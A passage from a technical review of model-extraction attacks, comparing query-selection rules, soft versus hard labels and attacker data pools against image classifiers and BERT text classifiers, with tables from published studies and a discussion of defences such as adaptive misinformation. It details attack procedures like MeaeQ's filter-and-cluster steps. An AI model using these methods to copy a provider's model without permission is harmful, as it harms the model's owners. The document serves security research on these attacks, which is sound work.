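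According to *MExMI*, model extraction and membership inference reinforce each other, since a better copy improves guesses about membership and those guesses improve the copy. Like the certainty reward in Knockoff Nets, this steers the attacker towards inputs that resemble the target model's training data, so it should work best when the pool contains such inputs. Any improvement over plain random querying would combine the effects of the weighting, the screening and the extra training. To isolate the effect of selection, random querying would need the same weighting and final stage.

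*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) combines the two attacks in the opposite order. The attacker first extracts a copy of a hard-label target through active sampling, to carry out membership inference with fewer queries.

### Nonsense, real sentences and agreement among models

Text attacks changed when both attackers and companies began to build on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text and released. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT models with queries made of randomly chosen words. With 67,349 such queries, their copy agreed with a film-review classifier on 92.8% of test sentences. Agreement rose to 94.9% when the queries were sentences drawn at random from Wikipedia.

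The difference was much larger with fewer queries. At a tenth of that budget, the copy was 75.9% accurate with random words and 89.6% accurate with Wikipedia sentences. By linear interpolation, reaching 89.6% with random words would take about 52,000 queries instead of 6,735, so using real text saved 87%. No selection rule in this literature has been shown to save that much over random draws from an ordinary public text corpus. Papers use the word "random" loosely, and Krishna and colleagues use it to mean strings of unrelated words.

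They then asked whether some of their queries were better than others. This test used a question-answering model instead of a classifier, so they scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how far two answers overlap in their words. The procedure had three steps:

1. They trained five versions of the target model on the original data, changing only the random seed.
2. They put the same queries to all five and sorted about 876,000 of each type by how well the five answers matched.
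3. They trained copies on the queries with the most agreement, on those with the least, and on random subsets of the same size.

The five versions agreed closely with each other on real test questions, with an average F1 of 90.4, but the average fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Copies trained on high-agreement queries consistently beat those trained on randomly chosen ones. The gap between copies trained on high-agreement and low-agreement queries was widest for small training sets.

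An attacker cannot apply this rule directly, because it takes five models trained on the target's private data. It still helps explain why uncertainty sampling disappoints. If five versions of the target answer a query differently, the answer depends on chance differences in training and reveals little about the task. Army of Thieves instead selects queries on which the *substitute* models disagree. The two findings are compatible, because the best query is presumably one that any version of the target would answer in the same way and that the substitute models have yet to learn. But the attacker observes only the substitute models, which may disagree either because they have something to learn or because the input has no sensible answer, and entropy does not distinguish between these cases.

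Krishna and colleagues suggested measuring agreement among extracted copies instead, but left this to later work. They also tried to adapt active learning using HotFlip, an algorithm that changes a text classifier's prediction by replacing parts of the text, but reported limited success.

Pretraining also mattered greatly here. When Wikipedia queries replaced the original training questions, the BERT copy's F1 fell from 90.6 to 86.1, while the F1 of a smaller network without BERT-style pretraining fell from 79.5 to 58.9.

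### Filtering a text pool for relevance, then clustering it

With only a few hundred queries, random Wikipedia sentences have an obvious weakness, which is that hardly any of them concern the task. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, found that when they sent random sentences to a hate-speech detector, one class could outnumber the other by as much as 30 to 1. Their attack does all its selecting before the first query:

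1. A public language model that judges whether one statement follows from another reads every sentence in the pool next to a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review."
2. The attacker keeps the sentences for which the model puts the probability at 0.95 or more.
3. The attacker turns these sentences into feature vectors and groups them by k-means, a standard clustering method, into as many clusters as there are queries to spend.
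4. The attacker queries the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster.

MeaeQ does not use a seed set, select queries in rounds or depend on a half-trained substitute model. It is also less likely than k-center to select outliers, because it picks a typical member of each group.

Dai and colleagues attacked four BERT classifiers that returned hard labels, one each for hate speech, SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB and AG News. They ran each attack ten times. The table gives mean agreement in percent at the smallest and largest budgets for which they report numbers.

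| Target | Queries | Random, one draw | Random, in rounds | Entropy | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| | 574 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| | 536 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| | 320 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
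| | 960 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

MeaeQ had the highest mean every time. Its lead over the better of the two random baselines ranged from 0.8 points on AG News to 33.1 points on hate speech, where the budget was an intermediate 382 queries. Its results also varied less, which is useful to an attacker who gets only one attempt. On IMDB with 320 queries, its standard deviation was 2.0 points, compared with 8.0 for a single random draw.

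MeaeQ's margin over random querying on hate speech is mostly due to how poorly random querying did. With 191 random queries, the copy scored 45.2% with a standard deviation of 0.0 over ten runs, almost certainly because it gave every text the same label. The classes are imbalanced 30 to 1, so 191 random queries contain about six examples of the rarer class. Almost any method that found more of them would have done much better, and entropy sampling was 27.7 points ahead of random querying by 574 queries.

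The two random columns report methods that draw sentences uniformly from the same corpus, one all at once and the other in several rounds with training in between. Their results differ by as much as 8.4 points, on AG News with 600 queries, and on SST-2 the multi-round version is five or six points better at every budget. The choice of queries cannot explain such a consistent difference, which probably comes from the training procedure. The difference is about as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to selection. Entropy sampling has no clear advantage over the multi-round version on SST-2 or AG News.

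Dai and colleagues report results at several query budgets, so some savings can be calculated. On SST-2, MeaeQ reached 82.5% with 201 queries. Random querying in rounds would need about 410 to match that, so MeaeQ saves 51%. On IMDB, MeaeQ reached 73.4% with 200 queries, more than a single random draw achieved with 800, so it saves at least 75%. Dai and colleagues say that MeaeQ cuts the number of queries by more than half. These percentages are high, but the budgets are small, so the savings amount to a few hundred queries.

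The ablation suggests that most of MeaeQ's advantage comes from the relevance filter. On SST-2, removing the filter hurt performance at every budget, while removing the clustering hurt less as the budget grew. Without clustering, MeaeQ draws at random from the relevant sentences, so at larger budgets random querying from a filtered pool would gain much of the same advantage. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that clustering changes nothing when the budget equals the number of relevant sentences.

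Dai and colleagues also attacked a hate-speech detector built by prompting GPT-3.5. With about 1,531 queries, the best MeaeQ copy matched the detector's output on 85.4% of test texts, compared with 76.6% for the best entropy copy and 59.8% for the best random one. Each figure is the highest of ten attempts, which favors methods whose results vary more. The study did not test k-center, which had the highest average gain on text in ActiveThief.

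Marich's text experiment included k-center. Karmakar and Basu attacked a BERT classifier of BBC News articles, using AG News as the pool. With 474 queries, Marich reached 85.45% accuracy, entropy sampling 79.25%, random querying about 76% and k-center 70.45%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 6 points for Marich and about 17 for random querying, so Marich's nine-point lead over random querying is less than two standard errors. Dai and colleagues object to pools like this one because an attacker who already has news articles knows more about the training data than a true outsider would.

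Clustering has also worked on graph classifiers, which label the nodes of a network such as a set of papers linked by citations. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) selected nodes near k-means centres. With 100 queries, this method beat random selection by 2.0 to 5.7 points of agreement on five datasets, and its advantage was larger at smaller budgets. On one of those datasets, k-center and entropy sampling scored 16 to 20 points below random selection.

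### Which margins are comparable

The papers are most comparable on attacks that query CIFAR-10 classifiers with ImageNet images and receive hard labels. In ActiveThief, entropy improved agreement over random querying by an average of 0.1 points and k-center by 1.0. In Army of Thieves, agreement was 1.6 points lower than random querying with entropy and 1.2 lower with k-center. Marich measures accuracy instead, and with its pretrained ResNet-18, entropy was 0.6 points below random querying and k-center 0.2 above. The budgets and networks also differ, but all six differences are under two points. The only larger difference came from Marich's small network, where k-center was 3.5 points below random querying.

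On text, ActiveThief and MeaeQ both attacked AG News and IMDB classifiers with Wikipedia sentences and hard labels. In MeaeQ, entropy sampling beat a single random draw at all three reported budgets on both tasks, by 0.4 to 9.4 points. ActiveThief's average gains were 1.4 points on AG News and 2.5 on IMDB. The results agree on the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size, because ActiveThief used at least ten times as many queries and a much weaker kind of network.

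The largest margins in these papers are not directly comparable. Marich's 27-point margin comes from a linear classifier, and MeaeQ's 33-point margin is over a baseline that could barely distinguish two classes. The five-point average in Army of Thieves compares five networks with one. Krishna and colleagues' gain from using agreement among models is on question answering, and their selection rule requires data that the attacker lacks.

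Few of the margins over random querying can be converted into a number of queries saved. Army of Thieves reports results for a single query budget, and Marich's tables give one budget per attack. MeaeQ's tables allow the calculation, but the result depends on which of its two random baselines is used.

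## How the detail of the model's answers changes the comparison

ActiveThief, Marich, Army of Thieves and MeaeQ tested selection rules on targets that returned hard labels, whereas the targets in Knockoff Nets returned soft labels. Their margins over random querying may therefore differ partly because the targets returned different amounts of detail per query.

### What a soft label teaches

In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) sent an ImageNet photograph to a classifier of 200 bird species, which gave its two highest probabilities to Anna's hummingbird (0.1364) and the common yellowthroat (0.1165). An attacker who receives hard labels, without the probabilities, would learn only "Anna's hummingbird".

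Soft and hard labels affect training differently. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, each training step moves the substitute model's score for class *k* in proportion to *y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ, the label's value minus the substitute's prediction. If the substitute already predicts the same probabilities as the target model, the soft label makes every difference zero and nothing changes. The hard label is 1 for the hummingbird and 0 for everything else, so training raises the hummingbird score in proportion to 0.8636 and lowers the yellowthroat score in proportion to 0.1165. The substitute then matches the target model less closely on this image.

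A soft label also shows how close an input is to a decision boundary. The logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities is zero where they are tied, and here it is ln(0.1364/0.1165) = 0.16. The hard label would be the same if the target gave the hummingbird a probability of 99%.

### ActiveThief with probabilities

Pal and colleagues tested the effect of soft labels (probabilities) at a budget of 10,000 queries. For each task, they reported the agreement that the best selection rule achieved with hard labels and with soft labels. The table also includes Fashion-MNIST results from their preprint, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

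| Target | Random, hard | Best rule, hard | Best rule, soft | Gain from selection | Gain from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.64 | 95.80 | 98.61 | 4.16 | 2.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.36 | 73.51 | 82.13 | 11.15 | 8.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75 | 64.20 | 77.29 | 0.45 | 13.09 |
| GTSRB | 67.72 | 72.71 | 86.90 | 4.99 | 14.19 |

On GTSRB, the probabilities added nearly three times as much as selection did, and on CIFAR-10, 29 times as much. Selection added more on the other two tasks. Pal and colleagues suggest that probabilities help because every query then gives a training signal to every output of the substitute model.

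Answering with probabilities instead of hard labels greatly reduces the number of queries needed on all three tasks in the published paper. On MNIST, 10,000 queries with probabilities gave slightly higher agreement than hard labels for the whole pool of 120,000 images. On GTSRB, 10,000 queries with probabilities beat every hard-label result up to 30,000 queries, a reduction of at least two-thirds.

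This test cannot show whether selection matters more or less once the target returns probabilities, because Pal and colleagues did not report results for random querying with probabilities. The 77.29% on CIFAR-10 might be ten points higher than random querying would achieve, or the same.

### Two opposing expectations

One could expect richer answers to make selection less useful, because even a random input then reveals a lot. The threshold on a line from the start of the report gives an extreme case. Suppose the target's probability of "yes" follows a logistic curve with slope *a* and threshold *t*, so that

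ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*x* − *t*)

An attacker who happens to query *x* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.8 receives the probabilities 0.119 and 0.731, for which the left-hand side is −2 and 1. The slope is therefore 3/0.6 = 5 and the threshold is 0.6. Any two different inputs would have given the same result, so a selection rule could not improve on it. Hard labels for the same two inputs would only place the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, and a binary search would need about nine more queries to narrow that range to 0.001. The argument is much weaker for a deep network, which has millions of unknowns instead of two, but probabilities should still reduce the advantage of a selection rule there.

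Soft labels could instead make selection more useful, because a better substitute model should give better scores. Wang and colleagues also found that substitutes trained on hard labels tend to overfit. An overfitted network is often overconfident, which would make both entropy sampling and k-center less reliable.

A substitute trained on soft labels can learn which images the target is unsure about. Entropy sampling would then find irrelevant photographs more efficiently, so its queries could get worse even if its scores improve.

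### Selection rules tested with both kinds of answer

Settling this requires an experiment that compares random querying with the selection rules using both types of answer, labels and probabilities. Such experiments are rare. Of the 44 papers on stealing image classifiers in Oliynyk and colleagues' table, eight used active learning, and of those eight, only ActiveThief is listed with both types.

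Wang and colleagues ran the full comparison, but only to show how badly existing attacks perform with hard labels. They attacked ResNet-34 classifiers using 30,000 queries from ImageNet. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives the percentage agreement, first for hard labels and then for soft labels.

| Querying | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
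| Knockoff Nets | 75.32 / 81.59 | 85.00 / 93.17 | 57.64 / 76.42 | 30.01 / 65.48 |
| Entropy | 75.26 / 81.61 | 90.47 / 92.79 | 56.28 / 77.38 | 32.05 / 68.12 |
| K-center | 75.71 / 82.98 | 81.45 / 94.45 | 61.19 / 78.66 | 37.68 / 73.71 |
| DFAL | 76.72 / 80.42 | 84.79 / 91.41 | 46.92 / 64.56 | 20.31 / 53.24 |
| DFAL + k-center | 74.97 / 82.05 | 81.40 / 93.03 | 55.70 / 67.27 | 26.60 / 61.39 |

The Knockoff Nets row almost certainly shows results for random querying, since Wang and colleagues used an unlabelled pool and the official code, which lacks the adaptive policy.

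The type of answer matters far more than the query selection rule. Soft labels raised agreement under random querying by 17 points on average. On every target, random querying with soft labels beat the best rule with hard labels.

Averaged over the four targets, k-center's gain over random querying was 2.0 points with hard labels and 3.3 with soft labels. Entropy's gain fell from 1.5 points with hard labels to 0.8 with soft labels. Both changes come largely from SVHN. Without it, k-center gained 3.9 points with hard labels and 4.0 with soft labels. DFAL was below random querying by 4.8 points with hard labels and 6.8 with soft labels, mostly because of Caltech256 and CUBS200.

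Wang and colleagues' own attack adds a third comparison, and this one has five runs per result. The attack tries to recover the information that a hard label leaves out. The attacker finds the part of a queried image on which the substitute model bases its top class, covers a patch there with random pixels and spends part of the budget on sending the altered image. Covering the hummingbird-like part of the photograph described above might make the target answer "yellowthroat". The attacker also trains on the substitute model's averaged predictions for partly covered images that the target has never seen. Wang and colleagues ran this attack with random querying and with k-center, so k-center's point gain can be set out for all three cases:

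| Target | Classes | Hard labels | Hard labels with erasing | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.39 | −1.30 | 1.39 |
| SVHN | 10 | −3.55 | −0.86 | 1.28 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 3.55 | 2.97 | 2.24 |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 7.67 | 8.41 | 8.23 |

K-center's gain depends much more on the target than on the type of answer. On the bird classifier, the gain is about eight points in all three columns, with standard deviations below one point in the repeated runs. On targets with ten classes, it is small or negative. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to k-center covering the classes better when there are many, which would also fit its steady gains on traffic signs in ActiveThief.

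A similar gain in percentage points may still save more queries with soft labels than with hard labels. On the bird classifier, k-center produced 24% fewer disagreements than random querying when both used soft labels, and 11% fewer when both used hard labels. If random querying's agreement levels off as it nears its limit, it would need more extra queries to gain eight points at 65% agreement than at 30%. Wang and colleagues give soft-label results for only one query budget, which is not enough to calculate the saving.

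The comparison also depends on how success is measured. With soft labels, k-center's copy of the Caltech256 classifier scored 2.2 points higher than random querying's on agreement but 2.2 points lower on accuracy. Over the four targets, k-center's average gain in accuracy was 1.7 points with soft labels and 1.6 with hard labels. These results give little support to either expectation.

Only the erasing results come from repeated runs, and the other figures look noisy. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, k-center was 4.5 points more accurate than random querying when the substitute was a ResNet-50, but 18 points less accurate when it was a VGG-16, an older design.

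Army of Thieves reports entropy and k-center results for CIFAR-10, Caltech256 and CUBS200 that match Wang and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so Jindal and colleagues almost certainly copied them. But its random baseline on CUBS200 is 36.90%, compared with Wang and colleagues' 30.01%. This reduces k-center's gain over random querying from 7.7 points to 0.8. Army of Thieves is therefore weak evidence that k-center only matches random querying on a pretrained network.

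### Partial answers

Many services return something between a hard label and a full soft label. Orekondy and colleagues tested several such answers on a target with 256 classes. In the top-*k* version, the target returns its *k* highest probabilities and sets the rest to zero. In the rounded version, it returns every probability to a fixed number of decimals. The table shows how much of the copy's accuracy survived compared with full probabilities:

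| Answer | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Top class only | 76–84% |
| Top 2 probabilities | 91% |
| Top 5 probabilities | 96% |
| All, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

Going by the first row, a copy that would otherwise be 75% accurate would lose 12 to 18 points of accuracy to truncation. Orekondy and colleagues describe the effect as slight, which is fair for the last two rows but not for the first.

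About half or more of the loss disappears when the target returns a second class with its probability. An attacker who receives the top five is therefore much closer to the soft-label case. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* noted in 2019 that the image service Clarifai returned its top ten labels and Google Cloud Vision up to 20, out of more than 10,000, and predicted that attacks on them would be less effective. The top-five result suggests that the reduction might be modest, at least where a few classes hold most of the probability.

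The same paper compared copies trained on full probabilities with copies trained on the top class alone, using random ImageNet queries. With only the top class, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 41.9% on Caltech256 and from 54.8% to 18.0% on CUBS200. The paper attributes the loss to the number of classes and describes it as low or zero on the three targets with fewer classes. That is true of GTSRB (43 classes), where accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.6%, and roughly true of the eye scans (five classes), where it fell from 59.3% to 54.7%. But on CIFAR-10 it fell from 71.1% to 53.6%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, far fewer than GTSRB, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

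The CIFAR-10 result may be unreliable. A copy trained on the same classifier's full probabilities was 88.2% accurate in the paper's main experiment but only 71.1% accurate in this test. The paper does not explain this 17.1-point gap, which is as large as the apparent effect of removing the probabilities.

### When labels are enough

Every paper in Oliynyk and colleagues' survey that compared probabilities with hard labels found that probabilities gave better copies. The size of the advantage depends on what the attacker queries. Shafran and colleagues found that probabilities helped mainly when the attacker knew little about the target's data and sent images very unlike it. Otherwise, probabilities gave no significant improvement over hard labels, or even over the true labels.

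More recent label-only attacks fit this pattern. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues trained close copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers using only labels, so probabilities could add little. Neither they nor *LoMime* (2026) varied the type of answer, so their results show that label-only extraction works, but not how having only labels changes the value of selecting queries.

Attackers who generate their own queries have also narrowed the gap between hard-label and soft-label attacks. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) reported copies about as accurate as those from earlier soft-label methods. Because the attacks themselves differed, this result doesn't show that the probabilities were of no use.

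### Deliberately wrong answers

A provider can also make its answers less useful by falsifying some of them. In 2020, Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed a defence called adaptive misinformation, in which the target returns misleading answers when its highest predicted probability is below a threshold. Genuine customers mostly send inputs for which this probability is above the threshold, so they receive few misleading answers.

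Wang and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. At a threshold of 0.7, the target's own accuracy fell from 91.56% to 89.10%. The copy's accuracy fell by 0.8 points with random querying, 9.4 with entropy and 14.5 with k-center. Without the defence, the three copies' accuracies had been within a quarter of a point of one another. Entropy and k-center probably lost more because they select unusual or uncertain images, which are the ones that receive false answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the copy made with random querying lost 19.5 points but was still more accurate than the other two.

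Random errors should be less of a problem for active attackers. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) includes a theorem that active learning needs only a logarithmic factor more queries when the target answers every query correctly with a probability clearly above one half. Adaptive misinformation breaks that condition because it concentrates errors on particular inputs, where the answer may be wrong nearly every time.

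## How the pool of inputs changes the comparison

A selection rule can only choose among the inputs in the attacker's pool. Published attacks use different pools, from the target model's own training images to random noise. The pool affects how well random querying does and how much a selection rule can improve on random querying.

### Four kinds of pool

Oliynyk and colleagues sort the attacker's data into four kinds. Original data come from the same distribution as the target model's training set. Problem-domain data show the same kinds of thing but come from another source. Non-problem-domain data are real images of other subjects, such as holiday photographs sent to a traffic-sign classifier. In the data-free case, the attacker has no real images and uses artificial ones, either noise or generated pictures. Of the 44 papers on stealing image classifiers in their table, 49% used non-problem-domain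 data, 33% original data, 27% artificial data and 18% problem-domain data, with some papers using more than one kind.

Researchers disagree about which pools a real attacker could get. Pal and colleagues think that even small amounts of problem-domain data could be difficult and expensive to collect, and *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that attackers can rarely find data like the target's online. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it highly plausible that an attacker could gather images like the target's, which would make attacks that use them potentially the most threatening. The answer surely depends on the target, since photographs of cats and trucks are much easier to find than graded eye scans.

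The categories also overlap. ImageNet usually counts as non-problem-domain data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, yet it contains many thousands of photographs of dogs, birds and ships, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Shafran and colleagues suspect that a similar overlap explains why ImageNet queries helped so much against classifiers of indoor scenes and everyday objects.

With original data, nearly every image is relevant, so a selection rule helps only by skipping images whose answers the substitute model could already predict. With non-problem-domain data, the rule must also find the relevant images. An attacker who generates images can ask for equal numbers of each class, but the images may look very similar.

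### Classes the target model rarely assigns

With a poor pool, the target model may assign almost no inputs to some classes. When Pal and colleagues sent random noise to their classifiers, "frog" dominated the answers on CIFAR-10 and "6" dominated on MNIST.

No selection rule can do much about a class that is nearly absent from the pool. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 inputs and the target would assign only ten of them to a given class. An attacker who sends 10,000 random queries will find one of the ten on average and has a 35% chance of finding none. Even a perfect rule would find only ten. K-center on probability vectors would probably miss them, because a random seed set of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an example for the substitute model to learn from.

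Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, measured how much this imbalance matters. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", much as a substitute model imitates a target. The teacher returned soft labels. Nayak and colleagues trained students on noise, first as it came and then with roughly equal numbers of images from each class the teacher predicted. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent, with standard image distortions added during training:

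| Task | Noise, unbalanced | Noise, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.01 | 95.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 38.37 | 74.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.50 | 67.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.30 | 18.20 |

Balancing helped much less on MNIST when the images were photographs of house numbers, which already gave 98.81% accuracy without it. On CIFAR-10, balancing the house-number set raised accuracy from 72.33% to 79.19%, but Nayak and colleagues balanced it by adding photographs from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, which may have helped for reasons other than balance.

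Balancing the classes is much easier for a teacher's owner than for an attacker, because it can take many queries. The procedure draws an image, gets its class from the teacher and discards the image if that class is full. To collect 5,000 images in each of ten classes when one class makes up 1% of the answers, an attacker would have to send about 500,000 queries and discard 90% of the images. A selection rule that uses the substitute model's predictions can do some of this balancing without extra queries, though only for classes the substitute already recognises.

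### One attack, three pools

Oliynyk and colleagues compared pools directly. They attacked a ResNet-34 they had trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using random queries and receiving only hard labels. The substitute was a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. The original data were CIFAR-10 images, and the problem-domain data came from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. The artificial images came from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The table gives percent agreement on the CIFAR-10 test set. The last two columns show agreement on images held back from the attacker's own pool, the only agreement the attacker could measure.

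| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated | CINIC-10, held back | Generated, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50 | 71.49 | 66.32 | 67.70 | 91.22 |
| 5,000 | 88.54 | 82.24 | 69.52 | 72.16 | 92.24 |
| 10,000 | 91.01 | 84.69 | 73.40 | 74.13 | 92.38 |
| 20,000 | 92.40 | 87.52 | 76.19 | 75.89 | 92.84 |
| 45,000 | 93.40 | 89.64 | 77.28 | 77.88 | 92.94 |

At 10,000 queries, switching from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 lowered agreement by 6.3 points, and switching to generated images lowered it by 17.6. These drops are about 3.5 and 10 times K-center's average gain over random querying on images in ActiveThief, which was 1.8 points. The drops were similar for the other two targets, at 6.7 and 17.1 points for a smaller network and 5.9 and 21.7 for a pretrained ResNet-34.

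The reduction in the number of images needed is even larger. Agreement was slightly higher with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images than with 5,000 from CINIC-10, a reduction of at least 80%, and much higher than with 45,000 generated images, a reduction of at least 97%.

The CINIC-10 column may make problem-domain data look better than they are. CINIC-10's 270,000 images include all 60,000 from CIFAR-10, and Oliynyk and colleagues do not mention removing them. If they kept them, 10,000 random draws would contain about 2,200 CIFAR-10 images. Interpolating in the first column suggests that those images alone would give about 84% agreement, close to the reported 84.69%, so a pool of entirely new photographs could do worse.

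A poor pool lowers agreement less when the substitute is pretrained. When the substitute was a small network trained from scratch, 10,000 queries gave 81.05% agreement using CIFAR-10 images, 71.91% using CINIC-10 and 43.49% using generated images. The drop to generated images is more than twice as large as for the pretrained ResNet-18. Pretraining on millions of photographs presumably makes up for some of what the generated images lack.

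Pretraining also affects how generated images compare with unrelated photographs, a comparison Oliynyk and colleagues did not run themselves. They report that their attack with generated images beat all earlier attacks that used data from outside the problem domain, at budgets below 20,000 queries. But ActiveThief, whose substitute started from scratch, reached 63.75% agreement with 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, about 20 points more than Oliynyk and colleagues' small network reached with generated images. The targets and networks differ, but pretraining could easily explain the reported advantage.

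### When the attacker's own score misleads

An attacker who compared the two replacement pools by agreement on held-back data would choose the wrong one. After 10,000 queries, this score is 92% for the generated images and 74% for CINIC-10, but CINIC-10 is 11 points better on the target's real task. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this to complexity. CINIC-10 is harder to classify than CIFAR-10, so the attacker underestimates the copy trained on it, while the generated images are easier, so the attacker overestimates the copy trained on them. They conclude that an attacker should prefer problem-domain data at least as complex as the target's.

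The way they made the images helps explain why the images were so easy. For each class, they wrote one or more short prompts, such as "cat photo" or "green frog photo", and a list of things to exclude. The list ruled out distorted anatomy, but also blurred backgrounds, cropped subjects and partial views, which are found in real photographs. The program also often produced similar images. "Airplane" gave the same type of aircraft in flight every time, so they used "plane" instead. "Bird photo" kept giving birds of one size and colour, so they listed about 30 kinds of bird.

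The held-back score is also a poor guide to progress. Between 1,000 and 45,000 generated images, it rose by less than two points while real agreement rose by 11. On the pretrained target, the score rose from 96.46% at 5,000 queries to 97.10% at 20,000, while real agreement fell from 72.14% to 69.16%. An attacker who used this score to set the seed size or the number of rounds would tune the selection rule to the wrong task. However, a very high score after only 1,000 queries may mean the pool is too easy.

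The evidence that complexity itself helps is weak. It comes from comparing two pools that also differ in whether the images are real, and possibly in how many of the target's training images they contain. Pal and colleagues remark that CIFAR-10, which they describe as less diverse than ImageNet, did consistently worse as a pool. This also suggests that complexity helps, but they did not say which targets they meant. For their CIFAR-10 target, the CIFAR-10 pool would have been the original distribution, which did best in Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison.

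### Text pools

The subject of the pool also affects the extraction of text classifiers. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, attacked four BERT classifiers that returned soft labels. They queried each with its own training texts, with Amazon reviews and with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. TP-US and Yelp contain customer reviews, and Blog contains blog posts sorted by topic. The first three rows use as many queries as the target had training examples, and the last two use five times as many. The figures are accuracy in percent.

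| Queries | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training texts | 86.5 | 95.7 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 85.3 | 94.1 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| News | 84.2 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 83.1 |
| Reviews, five times as many | 85.8 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| News, five times as many | 85.5 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

Reviews worked better against the review and blog classifiers, and news worked better against AG News. On Yelp and Blog, five times as many queries from the worse pool still gave lower accuracy, so the better pool saved more than 80% of queries. On AG News and TP-US, interpolation gives savings of about 74% and 77%, although the TP-US figure rests on a difference of only 1.1 points. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) also found that extra queries from another domain did not make up for the mismatch. Choosing between two free collections of text by subject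 can therefore save more queries than k-center usually did in ActiveThief, where the median saving was 18%.

### Does extraction mostly reflect data the attacker already has?

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues argue that attacks with small query budgets succeed mainly because the attacker starts with data like the target's. They illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is the line *y* = α*x*, where the attacker cares only about inputs with *x* between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, two queries anywhere are enough to find α. If the boundary bends at both ends of the range, the whole boundary has five unknowns and requires at least six queries. Two more bends raise this to nine unknowns and at least ten queries. The boundary between 20 and 80 is the same in every case, but an attacker who doesn't know that range has to learn the whole boundary.

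Their main experiments use a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy that returns soft labels. An attacker who sent it only a random 10% of its training images got a copy with 79.21% accuracy, and 50% of the images gave 92.09%. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the same percentages of the training data gave 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with 83.64% for the target.

Shafran and colleagues then filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with other inputs. These improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker held 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker held half. When the other inputs were noise, accuracy was 47.24% with 1% of the training images and 82.56% with 10%. Replacing 4,500 noise images with training images therefore raised accuracy by 35 points. The remaining 45,000 noise images added only about three points to what the training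 images achieved alone.

They also altered the target so that unrelated queries would reveal nothing about its task. The target returned a false but consistent answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The benefit of extra queries shrank or disappeared, and some copies did worse than with no extra queries. The effect was weaker on MNLI for Wikipedia sentences and strings of real words, which share much of their vocabulary with the task.

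This last experiment depends on an unusual target. At a threshold of 90%, the alteration cut the classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 84.1%, so it also caused false answers to some genuine inputs. Shafran and colleagues present it as a test of their hypothesis, not as a defence. The experiment shows that an attacker needs relevant data if irrelevant queries are uninformative, but with ordinary classifiers, irrelevant queries do provide information.

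In their own tests, however, a copy trained on 1% of the training images, with photographs of house numbers for the rest, reached 75.33%, only four points below the copy trained on 10% of the training images. Adding about 49,500 pictures of digits helped nearly as much as adding 4,500 more pictures of animals and vehicles. Nayak and colleagues used none of the original images. Their student, trained on house numbers and TinyImageNet, reached 92.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.34% for one trained on the original data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concluded from its own tests that extraction still recovers meaningful behaviour when the attacker's data match poorly and queries are limited.

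The reply is limited because Nayak and colleagues had soft labels, kept about as many images as the teacher's training set contained, and did not count the images they discarded while balancing. TinyImageNet also overlaps with CIFAR-10, since both include cats, dogs, frogs and cars.

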